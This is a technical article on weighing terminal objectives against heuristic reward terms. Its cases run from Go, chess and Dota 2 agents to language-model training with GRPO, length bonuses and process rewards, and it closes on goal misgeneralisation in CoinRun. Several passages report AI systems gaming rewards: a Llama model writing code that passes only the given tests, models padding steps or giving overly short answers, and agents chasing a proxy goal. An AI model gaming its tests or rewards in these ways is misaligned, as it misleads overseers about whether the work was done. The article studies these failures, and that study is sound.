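| Move | Chance of winning | Margin when it wins | Average margin |
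|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Ambitious | 97% | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Reckless | 85% | 45.5 | 37.9 |

A program that maximises its average margin plays the reckless move and loses 15 times as often as one that plays the safe move to maximise its chance of winning.

### Training on the score

Pasqualini and colleagues describe it as folklore that AlphaGo's training method fails when the score replaces the result as the target, and they found no published evidence for this claim. The usual argument is that one point can change the winner, which makes training unstable. On a 9 × 9 board, for example, a program might divide the score by 81 to keep it between −1 and 1. One point then changes the target by only 0.012 but may decide the game, so a small error in predicting the score can mean predicting the wrong winner.

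To test the claim, Pasqualini and colleagues modified Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, to learn from the score on a 9 × 9 board. They trained it on 1.4 million games against itself. Although the networks learned from the score, a new network replaced the current one only if it won at least 55 percent of 400 games between them.

The program learned to play sensibly, but it lost 14 of 15 games against a strong amateur, often after being clearly ahead. Its only win came in one of the five games in which it searched 20,000 positions per move instead of 400. It seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better overall result, and in balanced positions it attacked to increase its margin and lost.

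Maximising the average score could explain some of this overreach, since it can favour a risky move that might win by a large margin. But Pasqualini and colleagues describe some of the attacks as "self-delusional", which suggests that the network also overestimated their chances of success. If it had estimated the score accurately, it would not have chosen an attack that was bound to fail.

They also compared the program with SAI, a similar program trained on wins and losses. After a comparable number of training games, the score-trained program was rated about 1,500 Elo points lower. On the Elo rating scale, a 400-point gap means odds of about 10 to 1, so the score-trained program would beat the strongest SAI network less than once in 5,000 games. This figure is an extrapolation, because they rated the program mainly through games against weaker SAI networks. It won 48 percent of its games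 against a network rated about 3,000 and 15.5 percent against one rated about 3,500.

These results support the folklore, but they come from one training run on a small board. The researchers also changed the network size and learning rate by hand when progress stalled, so a better schedule might have narrowed the gap. Because the program differed from SAI in more than its reward, the comparison can't show how much of the gap the reward caused.

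SAI shows that a program can learn about the margin without receiving a reward for it. Its network describes the chance of winning with an S-shaped curve, and one of the curve's two parameters roughly corresponds to the final score difference. The program learns both parameters from wins and losses alone.

### KataGo's compromise

KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, keeps the result as the main part of its objective and adds a limited reward for the margin. David Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives two reasons for this, which are to make the program more useful for analysing human games and better at handicap games. If x is the final margin, the utility is

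u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, b is the width of the board, which is 19 in a standard game, and c sets the importance of the score. Wu started with c = 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training. The arctangent levels off in both directions, so the second term stays between −c and c.

At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin its network predicts for the current position. The curve is steepest there, so the program gets the most credit for likely improvements of a few points, and little extra credit for unlikely gains of 50. Without this centring, a program 40 points ahead would be on the flat part of the curve. An extra point would then be worth less than a fifth as much, and the program might go back to playing slack moves.

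Suppose KataGo faces the three moves in the table on a 19 × 19 board, with c = 0.4 and a predicted margin of 5.5. If the ambitious move wins, it gains 10 points on that prediction, and the arctangent part is (2/π) · arctan(10/19) = 0.308. If it loses by 5.5 points, this part is −0.334. The average utility is therefore

(0.97 − 0.03) + 0.4 × (0.97 × 0.308 − 0.03 × 0.334) = 1.056

The same calculation gives 0.979 for the safe move and 0.924 for the reckless one, so the program plays the ambitious move. It accepts three times the risk of losing in exchange for 10 more points. (KataGo itself averages over a bell curve of possible scores, not just two outcomes.)

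The score term is therefore not strictly subordinate to winning. When the outcome is uncertain, KataGo gives up some chance of winning for more points, as does the agent with the fixed weight of 0.02 discussed earlier. Near the predicted score, one extra point is worth about two-thirds of a percentage point of winning chance. At c = 0.4, every win has a utility above 0.6 and every loss has one below −0.6, so KataGo always prefers a certain win to a certain loss. But the bounds on the score term only prevent it from giving up more than 40 percentage points of winning chance, which is a loose limit. In most positions the conflict is milder than in the table, because gaining points usually makes a win more likely as well.

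Wu didn't test the score term separately, so its effect on KataGo's win rate is unknown. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF, a strong earlier program, under equal search limits. It therefore played very well with the term, but its many other improvements could have hidden a small drop in win rate from the score term.

KataGo's network learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board, as well as who will win. When Wu removed the score and ownership predictions in a two-day training run, the program's rating fell from 1,329 to 1,139. Reaching that lower rating took 1.65 times as much training as it did with the predictions. According to Wu, the predictions help because the result depends on the sum of many local outcomes. If the network wrongly predicts who will own one corner, the correction applies to that corner, whereas a lost game doesn't show where the mistake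 was. Predicting a heuristic can therefore speed up learning without making the program maximise it.

### Leela Chess Zero's long endgames

Slack moves are more dangerous in chess, because a program that delays too long can lose the win to the fifty-move rule. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method, was known for "shuffling", or moving pieces back and forth in winning positions. Stockfish avoids this by subtracting a point per ply from its mate scores, but that works only once its search has found a forced mate. Leela Chess Zero mostly relies on a neural network's estimate of the result, and many moves in a winning position can have estimates close to 1.

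Leela Chess Zero's developers added a "moves-left head", an extra network output that predicts how much longer the game will last. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) lists several possible uses for it. The search could prefer shorter wins, and if it also did so in training games, the network might learn on its own to avoid shuffling (moving pieces without making progress). The announcement presents these benefits as hopes, since the developers were only starting to train networks with the new output.

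By April 2026, the preference for shorter wins was part of the engine's default search settings. The engine scores each position with a number Q, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the moves-left term applies only when Q is above 0.80 or below −0.80. The engine then takes these steps:

1. It estimates how much a move would shorten or lengthen the game.
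2. It multiplies this difference by a slope and limits the result to 0.03.
3. It scales the result by 1.65|Q| − 0.65Q², which equals 1 when the game is certainly won or lost.
4. It adds the result to the move's score if it is winning and the move shortens the game, or if it is losing and the move lengthens it.

The parameter list shows the slope as 0.00, probably because of rounding. In the final of season 26 of TCEC, a championship for chess engines, Leela Chess Zero used a slope of 0.0027. At that slope, a move that shortens a nearly certain win by 10 plies gains about 0.027, and the limit of 0.03 takes effect at just over 11 plies.

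The threshold keeps the term out of balanced positions, where a preference for short games could do the most harm. Above the threshold, the engine can still give up some certainty of winning for a faster win. Suppose one move has Q = 0.98 and leaves the expected length unchanged, while another has Q = 0.96 and shortens the game by 10 plies. The faster move gains roughly 0.025 from the term, which outweighs its 0.02 deficit in Q. If the only alternative to winning is a draw, choosing the faster move lowers the chance of winning by two percentage points.

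Giving up some estimated chance of winning for speed is less of a concern if the network underestimates the risks of a long game. Every extra move is another chance to make a mistake or run into the fifty-move rule, so a preference for speed may then win more games. The documentation doesn't report a test of this.

### How often the endgame goes wrong

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to check Leela Chess Zero's moves against perfect play in positions with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested an early network and a much stronger one, each with and without a search of 400 simulations per move. In the three-piece positions, the stronger network with search made no mistakes. The table combines their results for six types of four-piece endgame, covering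 20.6 million positions.

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made a mistake in about one position in 29,000. In the queen-against-rook endgame, the remaining mistakes occurred only in positions where the win, or the punishment for a wrong move, was many moves away.

These results show that an engine trained on game outcomes can preserve a win very reliably, but not how quickly it wins. A move that doubles the distance to mate counts as correct if the position is still winning. Haque and colleagues leave to future work the question of how often the engine would lengthen a win and run into the fifty-move rule.

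In one of their examples, the network's error was more than twice the maximum moves-left bonus for a single move. The position had two winning king moves and one that only drew. The network valued the drawing move at 0.914 and the higher-rated winning move at 0.850, an error of 0.064 in favour of the wrong move. The search chose the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations. At least in positions like this one, better estimates would protect the win more than a smaller bonus for speed would.

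### OpenAI Five: a shaped reward that stayed

OpenAI relied much more heavily on heuristic rewards to train OpenAI Five, a team of agents that beat the world champions of Dota 2 2–0 in April 2019. Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. A game takes about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions for each hero.

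Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the terminal objective as the probability of beating professional players. In practice, they trained the agents on a weighted sum of the result and about 20 other signals. Team members chose the signals and weights at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes. These are some of the rewards before any adjustment:

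| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying the ancient's full health | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | the hero who gains it |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | the hero who gains them |
| Recovering from almost no health to full health | about 2 | the hero who recovers |
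| Dying | −1 | the hero who dies |

Killing an enemy hero has a reward of −0.6 to correct for double counting. The kill also brings gold and experience, which have their own rewards, so the total is still positive.

Destroying one barracks or gaining 1,000 gold earns a larger reward than winning the game, so the weights don't put winning first. Berner and colleagues say they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that its guarantees don't apply. One reason is that a hero is rewarded for gaining gold but not penalised for spending or losing it, so the rewards don't cancel out.

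#### Subtracting the enemy's reward

Three adjustments change how these rewards work. The first subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. Without this step, both teams could earn more by avoiding each other and prolonging the game to collect gold. If every hero on both sides gained 1,000 gold, each would earn 6 without the subtraction and 0 with it. OpenAI (2018) says the adjustment is meant to prevent such "positive-sum situations".

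The subtraction also rewards defending. If the enemy would earn 4.5 for destroying a tower, a team that saves the tower avoids losing 4.5. But the reward still isn't equivalent to winning, because a team that could attack the base and end the game can instead keep earning a positive reward by collecting gold faster than its opponent.

The second adjustment weakens that incentive. It multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for every 10 minutes of play. After 40 minutes, the factor is 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13, so destroying a barracks or gaining 1,000 gold earns about 0.78, while winning still earns 5. Berner and colleagues introduced the factor because heroes become much more powerful during a game and collect more reward near the end, so the opening would otherwise have had too little influence on training. The factor also makes winning the largest reward at the stage when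 teams usually have a chance to finish the game.

#### From individual to team rewards

The third adjustment, "team spirit", determines how much of their rewards the heroes share. If a hero earns ρᵢ and the team average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing. At τ = 0.3, the successful hero receives 7.6 and the others receive 0.6 each. At τ = 1, all five receive 2.

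Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1, because the team wins or loses together. But full sharing makes it hard for an agent to tell whether its own action earned the reward, so they started at 0.3 and raised τ to 1 during training. In test runs, τ = 0 gave the fastest learning at the beginning, and τ = 0.5 did once agents were somewhat more skilled. The researchers expected τ = 1 to be best later in training, but the runs were too short to check this.

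Raising τ removes the conflict between a hero's own rewards and the team's, but the team's rewards can still conflict with winning because they include rewards for gold and buildings. OpenAI Five's training kept those rewards to the end, unlike methods that fade out the heuristic.

#### What happened without the heuristic rewards

OpenAI tested a reward based only on winning and losing in two versions of the game. In the one-on-one version, OpenAI reported that training with this reward was about ten times slower. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, while the best agent with heuristic rewards reached 90. TrueSkill estimates skill from game results.

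In the test with full teams, which was smaller than the main training run, the agents trained only on the result reached a rating of 155. Random play scores 0 on this scale and a hand-written program scores about 105. A gap of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80 percent of games, so the agents beat the hand-written program consistently. They learned much more slowly than agents with the full reward. They were also weaker in the opening than in the team fights near the end, which fits with a reward that arrives only when the game is over.

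This result surprised Berner and colleagues, and it differs from the Quake III experiments, where agents that received only the match result learned nothing. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the agents without heuristic rewards also had a planning horizon of one hour instead of three minutes, so that the result could influence decisions early in the game. The main agent also eventually reached a rating of about 254, far above the level of this test.

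The evidence therefore shows that the heuristic rewards made learning faster, but not that they led to the best final policy. An agent trained only on results might have caught up with enough training, or it might have levelled off first. OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of 7,257 public games, although this counts 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned. This record rules out a large conflict between its reward and winning against most human players, but it can't show whether a different reward would have produced a stronger team.

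OpenAI used the chance of winning directly for one decision, the choice of heroes, which the teams make in turn before a game. It trained a separate output of the network to predict the winner, calculated the prediction for all 4.9 million possible line-ups from a pool of 17 heroes, and used minimax to choose. This choice included no reward for gold or buildings, but the predictions were for games played by agents trained with the shaped reward.

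## Language models: correct answers first, then length, format and steps

Language models learning mathematics or programming can train on something close to the result of a game, because a program can check their answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this training in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the question plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually set γ = 1 and give a single outcome reward at the end, such as 1 if the final answer matches a stored one and 0 if it doesn't.

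Developers of language models often add heuristic terms to the reward for correct answers. A length term rewards short answers, because long ones take more computing time. A format term rewards answers that a program can parse, and a process reward scores the intermediate steps. Most developers care more about correctness than about these qualities, but a common training algorithm can make even a tiny bonus count as much as correctness.

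### What a correct answer leaves open

The outcome check is itself a proxy for a correct solution. A model that makes two sign errors that cancel still gets full reward. In programming, a model can pass the tests with code that works only for those tests, as the Llama model in Beigi and colleagues' experiments often did.

In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) took solutions that all reached the right answer and compared the one whose wording the generating model was most confident about with one chosen at random. Another language model rated each solution for validity, sufficient justification, consistency and relevance. Over half of the comparisons were ties, but the confident solution won more often than it lost, by 13.2 percentage points for a small model and 11.7 for a larger one. Correct solutions therefore differ in ways the outcome reward ignores, at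 least by the rating model's judgments.

### How group normalisation can undo a small weight

Older training methods use a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain that GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) saves memory by replacing the critic with a comparison inside a group. The model writes several answers to the same question, and answer i gets the advantage

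Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.01 for brevity so that it can never outweigh correctness. With four answers per question, two of them short, the advantages are:

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
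|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.01, 1.01, 1, 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| All correct, with a bonus of 1 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Two correct | 1.01, 1, 0.01, 0 | +1.01, +0.99, −0.99, −1.01 |
| All wrong | 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

In the mixed group, correctness dominates, as the designer intended. When all four answers are correct, they differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation gives a bonus of 0.01 the same effect as a bonus of 1. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation differently and get advantages of 0.87 instead of 1, for both bonuses.) When all four are wrong, the model learns to write short wrong answers, with advantages as large as those that usually separate right answers from wrong ones.

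Gwak and Ritter derive the same cancellation for any bonus whose variation is large compared with the tiny constant that programs add to prevent division by zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example with eight answers. If one answer's reward is higher than the other seven by any small amount, that answer has an advantage of 2.47 and the others have −0.35, the same as if one answer were right and seven wrong.

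Such groups become common as the model improves. If it answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time, 66 percent of groups of four answers are entirely correct. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) points out that the outcome reward alone gives no useful signal in these groups, so any differences in reward within them come from a bonus.

The designer can give the bonus only for correct answers. If all four answers in a group are wrong, each then gets a reward of zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is better than learning to give short wrong answers. The bonus still has its full effect in groups where all four answers are correct.

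Letting the bonus decide only where correctness is tied doesn't guarantee strict priority for correctness, because two ways of answering can produce four correct answers in a row without being equally reliable. Suppose long answers are always correct and short ones are correct 90 percent of the time, with a bonus of 0.01 for answers that are both short and correct. Short answers earn 0.909 on average and long ones earn 1, so the model should write long answers.

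Under GRPO, the model instead learns to give short answers. When one short answer appears with three long ones, its advantage is +1.73 if it is correct and −1.73 if it is wrong. The average is +1.39 because short answers are usually correct. The average advantage also favours short answers in groups with two or three of them. The model therefore moves towards short answers throughout training, losing 10 points of accuracy to gain a bonus of 0.01. When short answers are rare, GRPO favours them as long as they are correct more than half the time, however small the bonus.

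A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The short answer then gets +0.0075 if correct and −0.75 if wrong, which averages about −0.07, so the model keeps writing long answers. For rewards of 0 and 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this version simply raises accuracy, weighting easy and hard questions equally.

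### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward within the group before they combine them. The designer's weights then apply to the normalised values:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

A final step rescales the result across all the questions in a training batch. GDPO applies the weights after the division within the group, so that division can't cancel them. With a weight of 0.01 on brevity, the single short answer in the last example gets about +0.017 if it is correct and −1.73 if it is wrong. GDPO would favour short answers there only if they were correct more than 99 percent of the time, the same trade-off as in the original rewards.

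The NVIDIA-led team instead wanted to keep information that GRPO discards. GRPO gives two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 the same advantages as two answers with totals of 0 and 2, although in the second case one answer may have met two goals and the other none. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes the general case, in which normalising two rewards preserves only which one is higher.

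Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, rewarding correctness and format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8 percent accuracy and 80.7 percent correct format, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 percent for GRPO. GRPO without the division reached 29.3 percent accuracy but never produced the correct format, possibly because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format had less influence without normalisation.

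In the mathematics experiments, the models learned to satisfy an easy heuristic at the expense of a harder objective. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and staying within 4,000 tokens earned another 1. Under both methods, the models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. GDPO later recovered more of the lost accuracy than the other method. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the length constraint.

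Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of competition problems, AIME and AMC.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | AMC accuracy | AMC answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 82.9% | 57.2% |
| GRPO, any short answer rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 0.6% |
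| GDPO, any short answer rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 0.3% |
| GRPO, only correct short answers rewarded | 53.3% | 29.2% | 82.9% | 8.6% |
| GDPO, only correct short answers rewarded | 57.7% | 12.3% | 85.9% | 3.8% |

Only the last combination beat the original model on AIME while shortening most of its answers. But the AIME set has just 30 problems, so the combination's 4.4-point lead over GRPO with the same reward amounts to little more than one problem.

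In the programming experiments, a third reward was given for code that ran without errors, whether or not it solved the problem. With GDPO, this reduced the share of faulty programs on one benchmark, Codeforces, from 5.6 to 1.8 percent. But the share of tests passed fell there from 71.2 to 69.4 percent, and it also fell on the other three benchmarks. GDPO prevents the normalisation from changing the designer's weights, but it doesn't make the less important rewards subordinate.

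### Designs for shorter answers

A simple way to get shorter answers is to cut them off during training and count unfinished ones as wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried this on another 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*. A limit of 8,192 tokens reduced the average answer on four benchmarks from 10,177 tokens to 2,915 and lowered average accuracy only from 56.9 to 55.3 percent. But on AIME, accuracy fell from 28.9 to 24.8 percent, and with a limit of 4,096 tokens it fell to 19.2 percent. Accuracy fell more on these harder problems because they often need long solutions, and a correct solution that runs over the limit scores no better than a wrong one.

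Their own method, LASER, gives a bonus instead. A correct answer earns 1, or 1.5 if it is within a target length. A wrong answer earns −0.5 and an answer in an invalid format earns −1, and neither gets a bonus for brevity. LASER-D, a later version, sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by how often the model solves them, and regularly adjusts a separate target length for each group.

LASER-D and a close variant raised AIME accuracy by 6.1 percentage points and cut token use by 63 percent. These figures compare the same model before and after training, so part of the accuracy gain may come from further training to answer correctly rather than from the length reward.

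Like ELLA's bonus, LASER's can favour a less reliable way of succeeding, even though a correct answer always scores above a wrong one. A short answer that is correct with probability q earns 1.5q − 0.5(1 − q) = 2q − 0.5 on average. This exceeds the 1 point for a long answer that is always correct when q is above 0.75. The experiments suggest that the model often didn't face this trade-off, probably because much of its original text was repetition that it could drop without losing accuracy.

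Other designs compare the lengths of answers with each other instead of with a target. Efficient Reasoning penalises correct answers that are long compared with the rest of the group. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that models increased their reward by giving overly short answers, especially to simple questions, and that training accuracy initially fell while the total reward rose. A relative penalty always favours shorter answers, because some answer is always the longest, whereas LASER's bonus stops growing once the answer is within the target.

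*Don't Overthink It* (2025) describes a length penalty that grows with the share of correct answers to a question, so that the model can reason for longer about questions it seldom solves. With GRPO's normalisation, this scaling matters only in groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. If all the answers are correct, they share the same scaling factor, and the normalisation cancels it as it would any other weight.

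*S-GRPO* (2025) makes the model stop at several points in one chain of reasoning and answer from each. Earlier correct answers get a higher reward, and the model learns to stop once it has reasoned enough. As with LASER, an early answer that is sometimes wrong can get a higher average reward than a late one that is always right.

### Priority rules for several qualities

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to write research proposals, which have no single correct answer. A language model scores each proposal 0 or 1 on each of nine items. Five are primary: grounding in existing work, feasibility, a clear problem, method, and treatment of risks. The other four, which include writing and length, are secondary. The paper calls its reward lexicographic. As printed, the formula counts only the primary items if a proposal meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts all nine.

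| Items met | Reward as printed |
|---|---|
| 1 primary and 4 secondary | 5 |
| 3 primary and 4 secondary | 7 |
| 4 primary and 4 secondary | 4 |
| 5 primary and 4 secondary | 5 |

The highest reward therefore goes to a proposal that fails two primary items. Fixing one of them lowers the reward from 7 to 4, and a perfect proposal earns no more than a proposal that meets only one primary item. The training code may differ from the printed formula. A rule that puts primary items first would give five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item, since the secondary items can add at most four points.

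After one round of written feedback, the trained model's proposals still met more primary items on the test set than the untrained model's did with the same kind of feedback (an average of 3.17 against 2.68). But its first drafts averaged only 1.45, so few can have reached the threshold of four, below which the reward is an ordinary sum of all nine items. The results are therefore weak evidence for the priority rule. *EvoIdeator* attributes low scores on innovation and length to the rule, yet the trained model scored slightly higher on innovation than the untrained one (0.47 against 0.41), and only compliance with the length limits was lower.

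Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, don't combine the rewards into one number. They first train specialist models, such as one for sound reasoning and one for concise answers. A student model then writes an answer, and the program checks it in order of priority:

1. If the answer is wrong, the student learns from the specialist for correctness.
2. If it is correct but its reasoning scores below the group's average, the student learns from the specialist for reasoning.
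3. If it passes both checks but is less concise than the group's average, the student learns from the specialist for conciseness.
4. If it passes every check, the student stays as it is.

The student learns from a specialist by matching the specialist's probabilities for each next token in the student's own answer. The program also removes any part of a specialist's correction that conflicts with a more important specialist's correction, much as LPPG-RL does with gradients. When every answer in a group is wrong, brevity has no influence, because every wrong answer goes to the first specialist.

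Jang and colleagues tested the method on three mathematics competitions with a 30-billion-parameter model and compared it with GDPO and a reward that counts reasoning quality and brevity only in correct answers. In the table, 100 percent is the best specialist's improvement on each quality. The accuracy for the correct-answers-only reward is calculated from its published share of the specialist's gain.

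| Method | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.711 | 0% | 0% |
| Specialists with priorities | 0.745 | 103% | 47% |
| Extra rewards for correct answers only | about 0.734 | 40% | 49% |
| GDPO, equal weights | 0.559 | −154% | 356% |
| GDPO, correctness weighted 25 times | 0.700 | −2% | 91% |

Equal-weight GDPO cut the average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and lowered accuracy by 15 points. Unlike the earlier GDPO setup, this one also rewarded brevity in wrong answers, so the two sets of results are consistent. Even with 25 times the weight on correctness, accuracy was slightly below its starting level.

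The fairest comparison is with the reward for correct answers only. The priority method produced clearly better reasoning, but it was only about one percentage point more accurate, and the error margins nearly touch. In a second test with four specialists and five objectives, it again kept most of the gain in accuracy, but two lower-priority qualities ended slightly below where they started. Answers that fail an early check never reach the later specialists, so strict priority can leave those specialists contributing little to training.

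The method also needs several trained specialists to start, and it isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy under the priority order. Jang and colleagues repeated the training only for the version with two specialists, on a model and data that others can't use.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so a language model can learn which step went wrong. According to Yang and colleagues, people labelled the steps for the first large dataset of this kind. Later teams replaced these labels with estimates, letting a model continue from a given step many times and judging the step by the results. Another group found that such estimates often produce worse labels than people do. They likely overrate a flawed step if the model usually recovers from it and reaches the right answer.

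A score of this kind estimates the outcome, like an evaluation function in chess. Adding it to the reward at every step rewards the model for each high-scoring step, even if the final answer is wrong. If each plausible step scores 0.9, a correct five-step solution gets 5.5 (4.5 for the steps and 1 for the answer), while ten plausible steps that lead to a wrong answer get 9. The model can also repeat a good step for another 0.9 each time. With γ = 1, only the maximum length limits how much reward it can collect this way.

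Designers can remove this incentive by clipping the scores, so that a step above some threshold earns nothing and a step below it earns a penalty. They can instead reward each step for the change in score since the previous one, or score the whole solution by its weakest step. The table compares these rules, leaving out the reward for the answer. The clipping threshold is 0.8, and the first step's change is measured from a score of 0.5 for the question alone.

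| Solution | Sum | Clipped | Differences | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| The same, with the last step repeated five times | 9.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Five steps, the third at 0.3 and the rest at 0.9 | 3.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A single step at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

All three rules remove the gain from repetition, but they treat a bad step differently. If each step is rewarded by the change in score, the rewards add up to the last score minus the first, as in potential-based shaping, so the total is the same whether or not the third step was bad. The bad step itself gets −0.6, which marks where the problem was, but the next step's reward cancels that penalty. Unless the designer also sets the final score to zero, the model keeps a bonus for ending on a step that looks convincing.

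Clipping and the minimum penalise the bad step, but they also make extra steps risky. If the scoring model wrongly gives a low score to 2 percent of sound steps, a sound 20-step solution has a 33 percent chance of at least one mistaken low score, compared with 10 percent for a five-step solution. A model can reduce this risk by omitting or merging steps. None of the three rules gives a full explanation more reward than a single step with the same score, so the model writes out its reasoning only if that helps it reach the right answer.

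Another option is to score the reasoning as a whole and count the score only when the answer is correct, as the comparison method in Jang and colleagues' experiment does. Adding steps then doesn't automatically raise the score, and a persuasive but wrong solution gets no credit.

A reward for the quality of reasoning can also raise accuracy in ways unrelated to that quality. Gwak and Ritter trained a small model on 30 problems without giving it the answers, and treated the most common answer to each as correct. They added a small bonus among the solutions that reached that answer. Basing this bonus on the model's confidence raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.03 percentage points over training without a bonus. Basing it on how the model's uncertainty rises and falls within a solution raised accuracy by 2.08 points, although this bonus tended to favor solutions that the judge rated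 lower than random correct ones.

Part of both gains may come from normalisation, since any bonus that varies within a group creates updates when all the answers agree, even on a wrong answer. Gwak and Ritter included a control with random bonuses, but they note that a closer test would shuffle the actual bonuses among the agreeing solutions.

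## Whether the trained agent itself puts the terminal objective first

A designer can rank the terminal objective above every heuristic term in the reward and still get an agent that puts a heuristic term first in a new situation. The reward affects the agent only during training. After that, the agent acts on what it has learned.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates "goal misspecification", where the stated goal is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, from "goal misgeneralisation", where a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. The boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon is an example of misspecification, because it scored well on a flawed reward. In misgeneralisation, the reward is sound, but the agent scores badly on it because it skilfully pursues something else.

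### The argument that the ranking carries over

The case for expecting an agent to adopt the reward's ranking has three premises:

1. The reward ranks the terminal objective and the heuristic term correctly.
2. Training contains cases in which the two conflict.
3. The agent learns what decides those cases, not something that merely accompanies it.

If all three premises hold, the agent should also put the terminal objective first in new conflicts of the same kind. Methods for combining rewards mostly address the first premise, but the second can fail unnoticed.

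Suppose an agent starts in cell 2, the middle of the corridor, and can see where the goal is. During training the goal is always in cell 4, and the reward is 1 for reaching it, with γ = 0.9 and no bonus. The policies "go right" and "go to the goal" both take two steps and return 0.9. Their actions and rewards are the same, so this training cannot favour one over the other. If the goal then moves to cell 0, "go to the goal" still returns 0.9, but "go right" returns 0.

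Now suppose the goal is in cell 0 in 2 percent of the training episodes. "Go right" then averages 0.882 instead of 0.9, so the correct rule earns slightly more reward. An agent that stops training when its return is within 2 percent of the best may have learned either rule.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a policy can pursue a proxy everywhere and still get close to the best training return, provided the proxy rarely conflicts with the true goal in training. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and conflicts occur in at most a share ε of training levels, some such policy comes within ε of the best return. For example, if conflicts occur in 1 percent of training levels and 90 percent of later ones, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than 0.5 in each of them, that policy loses at most 0.01 in training and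 more than 0.45 afterwards. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that training does produce such policies. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, but in random places in the test levels. There, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

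Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent moving right picks up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The agent could plausibly have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find them anywhere.

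Other tasks needed more training examples in which the two goals conflict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese placed at random within a region around the top right corner of a maze. Going to the cheese sometimes conflicted with going to the corner, but the agent still relied on the location unless the region was quite large. The second premise therefore held in this experiment, but the third did not.

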